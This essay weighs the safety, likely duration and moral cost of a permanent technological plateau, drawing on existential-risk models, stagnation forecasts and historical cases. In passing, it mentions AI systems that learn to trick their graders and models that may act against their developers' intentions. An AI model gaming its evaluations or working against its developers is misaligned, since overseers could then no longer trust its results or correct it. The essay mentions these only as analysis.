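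A society on a technological plateau could run out of physical resources, such as rich ores or antibiotics that still work. If it had the means to destroy itself, it would also face that risk again each century, even if it survived the last one. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation could prolong a dangerous period in this way. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the same case in *Securing Posterity*, an essay in Works in Progress. If growth stopped, he wrote, "we would simply stagnate at this high level of risk" until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster ended it.

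The argument that a plateau would be unsafe assumes that humanity could reach a safer state by continuing to advance. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a single dangerous period between gaining the power to destroy itself and learning to control that power. Ord holds a similar view. If they are right, a society that permanently stopped advancing during this period would remain in danger.

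Bostrom thinks humanity needs more technology, insight and coordination, but that acquiring certain powers before gaining enough insight and coordination might doom any civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a discovery that is easy to use, causes extremely widespread harm and allows no effective defence. The atomic bomb might have been one if it had not required a rare and expensive material. The analogy provides an argument for a plateau, since a civilisation that stopped inventing would not make such a discovery.

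### The arithmetic of survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe occurs. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of getting through the whole period is

survival = exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. At a constant 0.1% a year, H reaches 1 after 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long is 37%. After 10,000 years H is 10 and the chance is 0.005%, or about one in 22,000.

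| Hazard per year | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The top row is a common starting point. Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% a century, when deciding how much to discount the future. That figure was an assumption made for the calculation, and nobody has measured the actual risk.

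When the hazard rate on a plateau is uncertain, using a single best guess tends to understate the chance of long-term survival. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001% a year. The average is about 0.05%, and a society facing that rate would have a 0.6% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the correct figure is about 45%, because the society very probably survives if the lower rate is the true one.

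### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

Much of the research on the trade-off between growth and existential risk has assumed that a society that stops inventing is perfectly safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) drops that assumption. It argues that if any existing technology is risky, further development can also reduce danger, by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. It finds that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

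The core of the argument is a simple model from the December 2024 version of the paper, in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology and is never zero. If technology keeps advancing, civilisation has a chance of surviving for ever, provided the hazard falls towards zero quickly enough for H to stay finite. If technology stops advancing for good, the hazard stays fixed at a positive value, so H grows without limit and the chance of survival falls towards zero, even if continued progress would have led to safety.

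Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The risk in any one year might be much lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear stand-offs, dirty industrialisation and biological hazards of the past century again. If the century were repeated enough times, it would presumably end in disaster at least once.

In the same model, faster progress is safer because H depends on how long a society spends at each level of technology. Suppose a society must spend 100 years at a level with a hazard of 0.1% a year and 100 years at a level with a hazard of 0.3% a year before it is safe. H is 0.4, and its chance of reaching safety is 67%. If it moves through both levels twice as fast, H is 0.2 and the chance is 82%.

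"Survival is impossible" means only that a catastrophe happens eventually. If the hazard stayed at one in ten million a year, the average wait would be ten million years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a society stopping at a low enough level of technology could have an arbitrarily long life expectancy, and that under some assumptions faster growth shortens life expectancy.

### Safety as a luxury

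The basic model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. To supply one, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard is

hazard = c × A^α × x^β

where A is technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, c is a constant, and β is larger than α. More technology raises the hazard, but a society that put all its gains into safety could bring it down.

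At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and each extra purchase means a lot to them. As they get richer, extra purchases matter less and staying alive matters more, so the planner starts to cut x, and the hazard peaks and then declines. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality follows the same pattern as countries develop. The hazard falls fast enough for lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption diminishes faster than it would if each doubling of consumption were equally welcome. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that it does.

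In their simulation, the risk that humanity destroys itself is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. Humanity has a 65% chance of never destroying itself, and leaping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

The paper doesn't simulate a plateau, but its equations imply that if technology halted today, the hazard would stay at 0.1% a year. The planner would not yet be willing to give up anything for safety, and since people would never get richer, that would never change. In this model, a deep slowdown is eventually as deadly as a plateau. With the simulation's numbers, lasting survival requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time, so that it rises more than 32-fold whenever the time elapsed doubles. If the number of researchers stayed constant and ideas got harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, technology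 would grow only as the cube root of time, rising 26% with each doubling.

The idea that wealth buys safety has some historical support. Three centuries ago people spent nothing on preventing a man-made extinction, because practically nobody had conceived of one. Ord estimated that by 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk, or roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the real effort, since it leaves out what people forgo because of safety regulations.

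### Old dangers and new experiments

The model so far contains only state risk, the danger that lasts as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as the first test of a weapon whose effects nobody fully understands. Halting technological development removes transition risk completely.

In an EA Forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a commenter called riceissa compared state risk to falling rain, in which people who run get less wet than people who walk. Riceissa compared transition risk to raindrops hanging motionless in the air, which hit a runner and a walker equally. To extend the analogy, someone who stands still gets soaked in the falling rain but stays dry among the motionless drops.

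Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that when all the risk comes from new developments, complete stagnation is "always the safest path of all". Merely slowing down may not help. If every invention carries a fixed risk, a slower society takes the same risks over a longer time. Slowing down makes it safer only if experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another. They may instead be less dangerous, because some precautions protect against many experiments at once. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases costs the same whether two laboratories or two hundred are working with viruses. So a society that slows down without stopping could end up worse off than one that either stopped completely or advanced at full speed, since it would still make every dangerous discovery and would live with its existing dangers for longer.

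Real societies face both kinds of risk. According to a passage from the 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's business commentary *Strategy* (2026), the safest growth rate "remains positive" as long as there is "any state risk at all". This is correct over an infinite future, because even a one-in-a-billion annual hazard eventually outweighs any finite gamble. 2PM goes further and concludes that zero growth is never the safe option once some risk exists, but that does not follow over a limited period.

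Suppose that reaching lasting safety takes 200 years and requires inventions with a combined hazard of 0.5, which means a 39% chance of catastrophe. If existing technology adds 0.1% a year during those 200 years, the total hazard H is 0.7 and the chance of reaching safety is 50%. A society that stopped and still faced 0.1% a year would have a better chance of surviving to any date in the first 700 years, but a worse chance of surviving to any date after that. If existing technology were only a tenth as dangerous, stopping would be safer for 5,200 years. Two people could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether to stop, because one cares most about the next few centuries and the other about the next million years.

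*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on the Progress Forum, takes a more careful position than 2PM. It criticises the habit of treating stagnation as safer than progress, but adds that stagnation is not always more dangerous either.

### How dangerous is existing technology?

Riceissa suspected that if growth stopped, the hazard would drop close to zero and stay there. Ord had put the risk of a man-made existential catastrophe over the next century at about 19%. Riceissa removed the parts due to future AI and unforeseen technologies, reduced the part due to engineered pandemics, and got a risk of between 0.3% and 4% per century.

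Trammell replied that the 19% mostly reflects things people haven't built yet. He guessed that most of the current risk comes from sources such as existing nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. If today's risk were 1% a century, stopping all growth might reduce it to 0.8%.

The two disagreed less than their argument suggests. Both had in mind a hazard on the order of 1% a century for a plateau starting then, and they differed mainly over how much of an improvement that would be. At 0.8% a century, a society has a 45% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Riceissa's range gives chances from 74% down to 2%. These were illustrative figures in an online discussion, but they show how much the chance of survival depends on a hazard rate that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

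The safety of a plateau also depends on when it begins. Riceissa would worry more about one that began just after the invention of something dangerous. AI systems have become far more capable since that exchange in 2020, so a plateau beginning now would preserve dangers from technology that did not exist then. The danger could also grow during a long plateau. Only a few countries can now build nuclear weapons and relatively few laboratories can engineer a virus, but others would have plenty of time to learn.

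### Can a society get safer without inventing anything?

A halt is fatal in the basic model because nothing except new technology can change the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a counterexample of their own, in which

hazard = A / (1 + t)²

Here A is technology, which makes the world more dangerous, and t is time. The divisor represents policies and tools that keep improving regardless of how fast A grows. The example is meant to show that acceleration can be deadly. If A starts at 1 and grows as the square root of 1 + t, H never exceeds 2, and the chance of surviving for ever is 14%. If A instead grows as 1 + t to the power of 1.5, H has no limit and catastrophe is certain.

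They do not apply the example to a plateau, but it can be extended to one. If A never changes, H adds up to exactly A over all future time. With A at 1, the society has a 37% chance of surviving forever, which is higher than the chance for either growing society. So a permanent halt does not make catastrophe inevitable if people keep getting better at managing what they already have.

How much this helps depends on how quickly the hazard falls. In the formula, it falls to a quarter of its starting value after one unit of time, which could be a year or a millennium. If a plateau starts with a hazard of 0.1% a year and the hazard takes a century to fall to a quarter of that, H never exceeds 0.1 and the chance of surviving forever is 90%. If the same fall takes 1,000 years, the chance is 37%.

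Slower improvement can still let a society survive much longer. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and falls to half that after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three, and so on. H then grows without limit, so the society's chance of surviving forever is zero, but it has a 63% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 40% chance of lasting a million.

A real plateau probably could not keep lowering the annual risk of catastrophe forever, because safety depends on tools as well as policies, and on a plateau there are no new tools. People could still disarm, inspect one another's laboratories, train crews better, and build more of the vaccine factories and disease monitors they already know how to make. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and this did not require a technological breakthrough. But people would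 still know how to build the bombs, and every later generation would have to keep the treaties. The risk would more likely fall for a while and then settle at some low level. If it settled at 0.001% a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about 90% over 10,000 years but close to zero over a million.

Recent models of AI development include the same elements on a much shorter timescale. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that a model in use brings some risk every month, because it has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions or to help someone do harm. Each gain in capability is assumed to add a further risk, however slowly the gain arrives. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause in development ends the second risk at once, while the first continues but falls as safety research accumulates. In that model, a year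 of safety research reduces the later hazard by about 64%.

Suppose AI stopped improving at a level that brought a hazard of 2% a year. If safety research kept up that pace, the total risk over all future time would be about 2%. If the research achieved nothing, the chance of surviving a century would be 14%. The 0.36 comes from an assumed scenario, and the easy discoveries in safety presumably run out as they do in other fields. It also applies to a world where only AI has levelled off. On a full plateau, safety research would also have ended, except for what people could do by changing their rules and habits.

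### Would carrying on be safer?

A technological plateau can be dangerous and still be safer than continued progress. Thorstad objects that believers in a time of perils have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this was largely true, and think their Kuznets curve provides the missing argument.

If Thorstad's doubts are justified, the case against a plateau is weaker, because continuing to advance makes sense only if technology can eventually reduce the hazard. Suppose the hazard only rises with technology. A society that stops advancing when the hazard is 0.1% a year would last 1,000 years on average. One that continues until the hazard is 1% a year would last another 100 years on average from that point. Neither would survive forever, but the first could expect to last much longer.

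The researcher Carl Shulman criticized the Kuznets curve argument in a comment on Aschenbrenner's early draft, which another reader quoted in the EA Forum thread. Shulman wrote that treating safety policy as the choice of a single planner for the whole world "is assuming away approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would never have built nuclear weapons, since there would be nobody to fight, and would have prepared properly for a coronavirus pandemic after the SARS outbreak of 2003. But even the largest country receives only a fraction of the benefit when it makes the world safer, and politicians think about their own terms of office. Countries also build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and getting richer doesn't end that fear.

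This is a serious objection to the claim that wealth brings safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of it. They say their result holds only to the extent that policy is, or will become, roughly optimal, and that severe and lasting policy failures could reverse it. The objection does not apply to the basic model, which has no planner and in which the risk from a constant hazard accumulates whoever is in charge.

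A plateau would not necessarily be safe, since rivalries and arsenals would remain. But if Shulman is right that safety depends much more on cooperation than on income, the growth rate is not the main thing to worry about. A plateau could be fairly safe if the world had learned to cooperate, but without cooperation the world would be in danger whether or not growth continued.

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

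A society that had removed every danger of its own making could still die out from natural causes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, estimate that this risk is below one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species last. At exactly that rate, humanity would have a 98.9% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 32% chance of lasting a million. The true rate could be much lower. It could also be somewhat higher than the record suggests, because only survivors can look back at the record. Bostrom mentions this problem in connection with humanity's own long survival.

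A man-made hazard of 0.1% a year would be at least 870 times as large as the natural risk, so the main danger in a plateau lasting thousands of years would come from people. Natural risk starts to matter over hundreds of thousands of years. Over that time, continued progress has an advantage because a more advanced civilisation might learn to prevent natural disasters or to survive them on other planets, a possibility that Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out of their model. A civilisation that stopped advancing now would have the beginnings of a defence against asteroids, since NASA shifted the orbit of a small one in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but nobody yet knows how to stop a supervolcano.

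## How long could a plateau last?

Humanity's technology could be anywhere between the bare minimum that people need to survive and full maturity, and today's world occupies only a narrow part of that range. A society might plateau there for a few centuries, but Bostrom argues that over longer periods it becomes increasingly likely to leave, either because a revival of invention moves it towards maturity or because a disaster leads to collapse and perhaps extinction.

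A plateau with a 1% chance of ending in each century has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. For it to have at least an even chance of lasting a million years, the chance of it ending would have to be below about 0.007% per century, or one in 14,000.

Suppose the 1% consists of a 0.8% chance of renewed progress and a 0.2% chance of a disaster from which nobody recovers. Four in five such plateaus would then end in progress, making them long delays rather than permanent stagnation. The other one in five would be permanent because they would end in disaster. Halving the risk of disaster would make plateaus last longer on average, but it would also reduce the permanent share from 20% to 11%, because society would have more time to find a way out.

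Bostrom's argument works only if the chance of a break doesn't shrink towards zero too quickly. People living on a plateau would have some reason to lower their estimate of that chance as time passed. Suppose a plateau is equally likely to be fragile, with a 10% chance of breaking each century, or durable, with a 0.1% chance. At first, the chance of a break in the next century is about 5%. After 1,000 quiet years it is 2.7%, since a fragile plateau would probably have ended by then. After 5,000 years it is 0.15%, so a plateau that had already lasted for millennia would probably last for millennia more.

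### MacAskill's case for a long stagnation

MacAskill thought in 2022 that stagnation was the likeliest course for this century. He estimated that research productivity had fallen at least 500-fold since 1800, and he expected a shrinking population to limit the supply of researchers. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gave these probabilities for the years to 2100:

| Path of the world economy | Probability |
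|---|---|
| Growth slows, tending towards stagnation | 35% |
| Growth speeds up, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
| Growth continues at 2–4% a year | 25% |
| A catastrophe kills billions of people | 10% |

The 35% covers any marked slowing of growth, so the probability of an actual plateau would be lower. MacAskill also warned that he would probably disagree with several of his numbers by the time the book came out.

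He accepted that a single country could end a worldwide stagnation by restarting sustained progress, and that with many different societies changing over time, one probably would. But he saw several reasons why none might do so for centuries or even millennia.

One reason a plateau could last a long time is that the world increasingly shares a single culture. If that culture turned against science, there might be no group left to continue research. Modern secular culture has already changed some religious groups that used to have very large families. A world government could make holdouts even less likely by imposing one policy everywhere.

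A falling population would also make a restart harder, because an unusual society would have fewer people. MacAskill pointed out that even if a country's people had more children, it would need hundreds of years to grow large enough to drive new technology, so they would have to want large families for some reason other than technological progress. Finally, repeated disasters could keep setting societies back before they escaped the plateau.

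MacAskill then did a short calculation. Even if stagnation had a 90% chance of lasting only a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years, its expected length would be

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

The 10% is an illustrative figure, not a measured probability, but it contributes 1,000 of the 1,180 years. MacAskill thought that over many thousands of years some culture would emerge and restart growth.

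### One society might be enough

Lifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, put the chance of stagnation this century at 5%. Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, collectively gave the same figure, with individual estimates from 1% to 10%.

Much of the gap between MacAskill's 35% and Lifland's 5% comes from different expectations about AI. Lifland gave an 80% chance that AI would transform the world by 2100 and assigned stagnation a quarter of the remaining 20%. By Lifland's reading, MacAskill gave such AI only about a 33% chance and thought stagnation about as likely as not without it. Lifland also expected some countries to try human cloning or genetic enhancement if stagnation threatened, since the first to succeed might become a world power.

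Lifland expected a stagnation to last 600 years on average, with less than a 2% chance of 10,000 years or more. If 2% of stagnations lasted exactly 10,000 years, the rest would have to average about 400 years for the overall average to be 600. Their average is not far from MacAskill's "couple of centuries", so the two mainly disagree about how likely an extremely long stagnation is.

How long a plateau could last depends heavily on how independent societies are of one another. If 100 independent societies each have a 0.1% chance per century of restarting progress, the chance that none of them does so in 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. If they all share one culture and one set of policies, so that together they have only a 0.1% chance per century, the plateau has a 90% chance of lasting that long.

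Lifland thought the world was still fairly varied and gave less than a 5% chance that it would become uniform and stay that way for millennia. A stagnant society would also lack the advanced technology that might help a government enforce uniformity. Lifland did not really consider population decline a separate obstacle, because a few cultures with large families could reverse it. Lifland found repeated disasters the most plausible cause of a long stagnation, but thought the best remedy was to prevent them and prepare refuges rather than promote growth.

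In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a reviewer on the academic blog Crooked Timber notes that MacAskill describes today's values as still open to change, like molten glass, but also describes global culture as homogeneous. These descriptions are in tension, though both could be true if the whole world were moving together and might still change direction. But then the culture could turn back towards science as easily as it turned away.

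The argument that one society is enough to restart progress is strongest when culture or politics caused the plateau. If research has become too hard for all the world's scientists, a society with a hundredth of them cannot restart progress through willingness alone. It would need 100 times as many researchers just to match the effort that had already failed. Machine researchers could supply that extra labor, even in a small country.

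### What the forecasters have said since

Both forecasts date from 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, MacAskill said, "I've really changed my view on AI timelines", and added that he took the idea of human-level AI quite seriously. His later work, as listed by the research organisation Forethought, is largely about preparing for such AI. It includes *AGI and World Government* (January 2026), written with Rose Hadshar. Lifland later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI surpasses people at nearly all mental work within a few years.

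Neither seems to have published a new probability of stagnation. MacAskill's 35% estimate now looks too high. It depended on a good chance that AI would not transform research this century, but AI systems already do some original research. His change of mind about AI also implies a lower figure.

The dispute over how long a stagnation would last is less affected, since it concerns what would happen if one occurred. But the likely cause has changed since 2022, when the main worry was that there would be too few human researchers before machines could help them. A plateau that began now would more likely come from AI progress stalling, or from governments stopping people from using AI for research. A ban on using AI for research might be easier to reverse than the stagnation MacAskill had in mind, because the machines would still be usable if people changed their minds, while a shrinking population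 would keep losing researchers. Governments would also have to keep enforcing the ban.

### How earlier stagnations ended

The government of Tokugawa Japan restricted contact with new technology, but the country did not plateau. The shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868, banned Japanese people from travelling abroad in the 1630s and soon confined European trade to a few Dutch merchants at Nagasaki. Gunsmiths went on making much the same matchlock guns for two centuries while European armies adopted better ones. But farmers improved their methods, many more people learned to read, and after 1720 scholars could study Dutch books on medicine and astronomy.

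Japan's seclusion ended because the rest of the world had kept advancing. American steam warships arrived in 1853 and forced the government to open its ports. The regime fell 15 years later, and its successors quickly imported railways, factories and modern weapons. During a worldwide plateau, there would be no more advanced country to force such a change or supply the technology.

Science in the Islamic world also slowed after leading Europe's for centuries. The *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future* report that historians disagree about when this began and how severe it was, but that a marked slowdown started sometime between 1200 and 1400. Printing is one measure of the later gap. Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 copies of books in the eighteenth century, while European presses printed about a billion. European scholars had translated and built on earlier Arabic work, so stagnation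 in one region did not stop progress worldwide.

Tasmania is closer to a plateau without outsiders. Rising seas cut it off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people gradually made fewer kinds of complex tools. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. People at one site had relied heavily on fish between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, but Tasmanians reacted with disgust when Captain Cook's crew offered them fresh fish in 1777. Their isolation ended with European colonisation, which killed most of them within a few decades.

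Tasmania shows that a small society can go thousands of years without a technological takeoff. But it had perhaps a few thousand people and no writing, so it is a poor guide to a world of billions with libraries and laboratories. Early humans made stone hand axes of broadly similar design for over a million years, but they belonged to other species, most with smaller brains than ours.

All of these societies either changed on their own over an extremely long time or met outsiders with more advanced technology. A worldwide plateau could end only in the first way.

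### Could a regime hold everyone back?

Research can start again anywhere, so a regime that wanted to freeze technology would have to control the whole world. Total surveillance, as in Bostrom's example, would address the most obvious threat, that people secretly do research or organise a revolt. But governments also fall because a ruler dies and the heirs quarrel, soldiers refuse orders, or officials' beliefs slowly change. To last 10,000 years, a regime would have to survive these risks for about 400 generations.

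Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In*, a 2022 paper, that artificial general intelligence could remove most of these threats. By this they mean AI that can do essentially everything people can do. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The founders record what they want in an AI system that understands it in detail, and not only in a written constitution that later generations can reinterpret.
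2. Machines keep many copies of that system and compare them regularly, so that they can find and repair any copy that changes.
3. AI systems replace the officials, police and soldiers on whom the regime depends. They do not age, and the regime can check their decisions against the original.
4. If most of the world's economic and military power backs the regime from the start, no rival is strong enough to overthrow it.

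Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concluded that such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

The second step is the easiest to defend, because error correction works very well. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a century, and machines reset every copy to match the majority at the end of each century. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same century is 0.03%, so the original has about a 5% chance of surviving for a million years. With 11 copies, the chance of losing it within a million years is about one in 200,000.

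This assumes that the copies fail independently. A mistake in the original design would be present in every copy, so comparing them would never reveal it. The founders would also need AI that reliably did what they intended, even in situations they had never imagined. Some current AI systems learn to trick their graders, and systems like that would be poorly suited to preserving an institution for a million years. Founders who disagreed about their goals might also leave the institution free to change its goals later. The paper makes a good case that very long lock-in may be possible, but says much less about whether anyone will try it or succeed.

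Locking in a regime also differs from halting technology. MacAskill believed that AI could make a set of values permanent but thought this irrelevant to stagnation, because "if we had AGI, we wouldn't be stagnating". That holds if whoever controls the AI wants growth, but a regime could instead use the AI to find and stop inventors. A society with such AI could probably develop much new technology quickly if its rulers allowed it, so by Bostrom's definition it might already be technologically mature and not on a plateau. To remain on a plateau, the regime would have to keep its AI good enough for policing but too weak to bring the society to maturity soon, and prevent anyone from ever improving it.

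A regime without such AI would need people to carry out its orders. It might last for centuries, as the Tokugawa shogunate did, but it would still be vulnerable to coups, succession disputes and changes of heart. Such AI is therefore the technology best able to make a plateau last for millions of years, though it is also the most likely to end one.

### Ten futures for the year 3000

Astronomers have also looked at humanity's distant future to work out what signs of technology they might detect on other planets. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) developed ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years. They began with basic choices, such as whether resources are scarce and whether one person, a few people, everyone or nobody rules, and discarded contradictory combinations. Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted descriptions of the worlds,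 which the researchers edited and expanded.

By the year 3000, four of the ten civilisations are still growing, at rates from 0.12% to 0.98% a year. Three have stopped growing at a higher level than today's, two have collapsed and then stabilised, and one swings between growth and collapse. Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that up to nine of the ten could last much longer than 1,000 years.

But several of the stable worlds are not technological plateaus. "Growth" here means growth in population and energy use, and the calculation assumes that energy use per person stays constant. In "Out of Eden", people who reject technology restore Earth to a pristine state, while autonomous systems in space keep making scientific breakthroughs. In "Living with the Land", about 400 million people live by simple tools and crafts, which is closer to a collapse without recovery than to a plateau.

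The share of scenarios that are stable, five of ten, also does not measure how likely stability is. Haqq-Misra and colleagues left out extinction by design and state that they do not consider any scenario more probable than another.

### What 200 simulations can tell us

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) turned the ten scenarios into a simulation. Each civilisation starts with a stock of resources. Every year it uses up a fixed amount of them, and its technology rises by a fixed amount. It collapses if the resources run out or a randomly timed disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some years, recovers part of its original resources and starts again.

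The researchers simulated 1,000 years of each civilisation 200 times, with small random changes to most of the starting values. Seven of the ten civilisations collapsed in every run. "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" never collapsed, and "Transhumanism", in which people have merged with advanced technology, avoided collapse in about two-thirds of runs.

These results follow almost directly from the inputs. Dividing a civilisation's resources by its yearly use shows when they will run out, before anyone runs the simulation:

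| Scenario | Resources last | Yearly chance of disaster | Runs without collapse | Time active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | For ever | 0 | All | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 25,000 years | 0.05% | About two-thirds | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 692 years | 0 | None | 91% |
| Ouroboros | 615 years | 0 | None | 87% |
| Restoration | 267 years | 0.1% | None | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 240 years | 0 | None | 38% |

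"Golden Age" cannot collapse, because Blanco and colleagues gave it no resource use and no disasters. "Deus Ex Machina", in which intelligent machines spread across the solar system, has enough resources for 692 years, and it first collapsed after 689 years on average. In "Transhumanism", the chance of disaster alone implies that 61% of runs should avoid collapse, which is close to the actual result. "Sword of Damocles", a high-tech world that constantly risks breaking down, has enough resources for 1,600 years, but with a 0.5% chance of disaster each year, it has less than a 1% chance of avoiding disaster for 1,000 years.

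Blanco and colleagues say that their model's values for how civilisations collapse and recover are "not based on empirical observation". They chose the values to fit their stories, for example by assuming that societies ruled by a few people take longer to recover. The random changes to the inputs were mostly about 5%, far too small to represent real uncertainty about the next millennium. Running the model 200 times therefore shows how consistently its assumptions lead to a result, but doesn't measure how likely that result is.

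The simulated technology levels are even harder to interpret. Technology in "Golden Age" rises by only a tenth in 1,000 years, which would be close to a plateau. Yet it rises 60 times as fast in "Living with the Land", where people have given up advanced technology. The machines of "Deus Ex Machina" build enormous structures around the Sun, but their technology would only slightly more than double over the whole period even if they never collapsed.

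The model is more useful for comparing ways to avoid or recover from collapse. In most of the scenarios that collapsed, the two most important inputs were the rate of resource use and the share of resources people recovered afterwards. In "Ouroboros", recovering 60% of the original resources instead of 15% or less cut the number of collapses from three to one, and small changes near thresholds like this had large effects.

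Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out how better technology could unlock new resources, for example through fusion power or asteroid mining. This omission is serious for a civilisation that keeps inventing, but less so for a society on a plateau, which could use only the resources it already knew how to reach.

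## How bad would a permanent plateau be?

If humanity stayed at today's level of technology for a million years, with eight billion people alive at any time, about 100 trillion more people would live. That is nearly a thousand times as many as have ever lived. Some philosophers still think this future would be almost as great a loss as extinction, because they compare it with the far larger number of lives that advanced technology might make possible.

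### The lives at stake

Bostrom reaches this conclusion from a deliberately simple theory of value. He assumes that a life is usually worth something, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. On these assumptions, the harm of an existential catastrophe is mostly the value of the future lives it prevents.

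If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there could be 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. With mature technology, people could also settle other star systems, which would give them far more matter and energy, and could support more life with each unit of these resources. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life. If most future minds were simulated human brains running on computers, the figure would be at least 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives.

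| Future | Lives | Share of 10^52 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction now | 0 | 0 |
| Plateau of 10,000 years, 8 billion people | 10^12 | 10^−40 |
| Plateau of a billion years, 1 billion people | 10^16 | 10^−36 |
| Biological people throughout the accessible universe | 10^32 | 10^−20 |
| Simulated minds throughout the accessible universe | 10^52 | 1 |

The billion-year plateau is better than extinction by 10^16 lives, but as a share of the maximum the two are practically equal. By that measure, extinction is also practically equal to a universe full of biological people, though hardly anyone would call those two similarly bad. Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, warns in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that describing a future as a tiny fraction of the best feasible one makes it sound barren. Such a future might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed.

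Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and Earth may stay habitable for a billion more. A billion-year plateau would preserve nearly all of the history on Earth that Parfit had in mind. A plateau looks about as bad as extinction only when compared with Bostrom's larger estimates of future life, which depend on space travel and, for the very largest, on simulated minds whose experiences are worth as much as ours.

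### The argument against giving up advanced AI

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a 2025 EA Forum essay, applies this reasoning to AI. Longtermists think that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority. The essay compares two scenarios. In the first, misaligned AI destroys humanity this century, and the future is worth nothing. In the second, people decide that advanced AI is too dangerous and never build it. Humanity survives on Earth for another 100,000 years, with lives about as good as today's, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes it out. The essay values the second future at perhaps a billionth of what was possible and concludes that the loss is "in the same ballpark" as extinction.

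The billionth is only an illustration, and Bostrom's largest figure would give a much smaller fraction. The claim that a future without advanced AI would stagnate forever is more doubtful. The essay gives reasons to think that settling other star systems would be extremely hard without AI, but people with 100,000 years to work on it might make a lot of progress. They could also change their minds about AI at any point during that time.

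According to the essay, a pause in AI development also raises the chance of stagnation. That is probably true, but the size of the increase matters. Suppose building advanced AI now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and waiting fifty years would halve that risk but create a 5% chance that the pause never ends. Going ahead would give an 80% chance of a mature future, while waiting would give about 86% (0.95 × 0.9). Waiting is therefore better even for someone who thinks a plateau is as bad as extinction. For that person, going ahead is better only if the chance of getting stuck is above about 11%.

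### Counting only people who exist

Many people doubt that someone who is never born has lost anything. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and the strictest version counts only people alive now. On that version, the 10^52 possible lives don't count, and a plateau is far better than extinction.

A plateau could still cost people alive now a great deal. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day and that the average person has about 40 years left. Suppose superintelligent AI led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching such an AI has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy as long as

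(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%.

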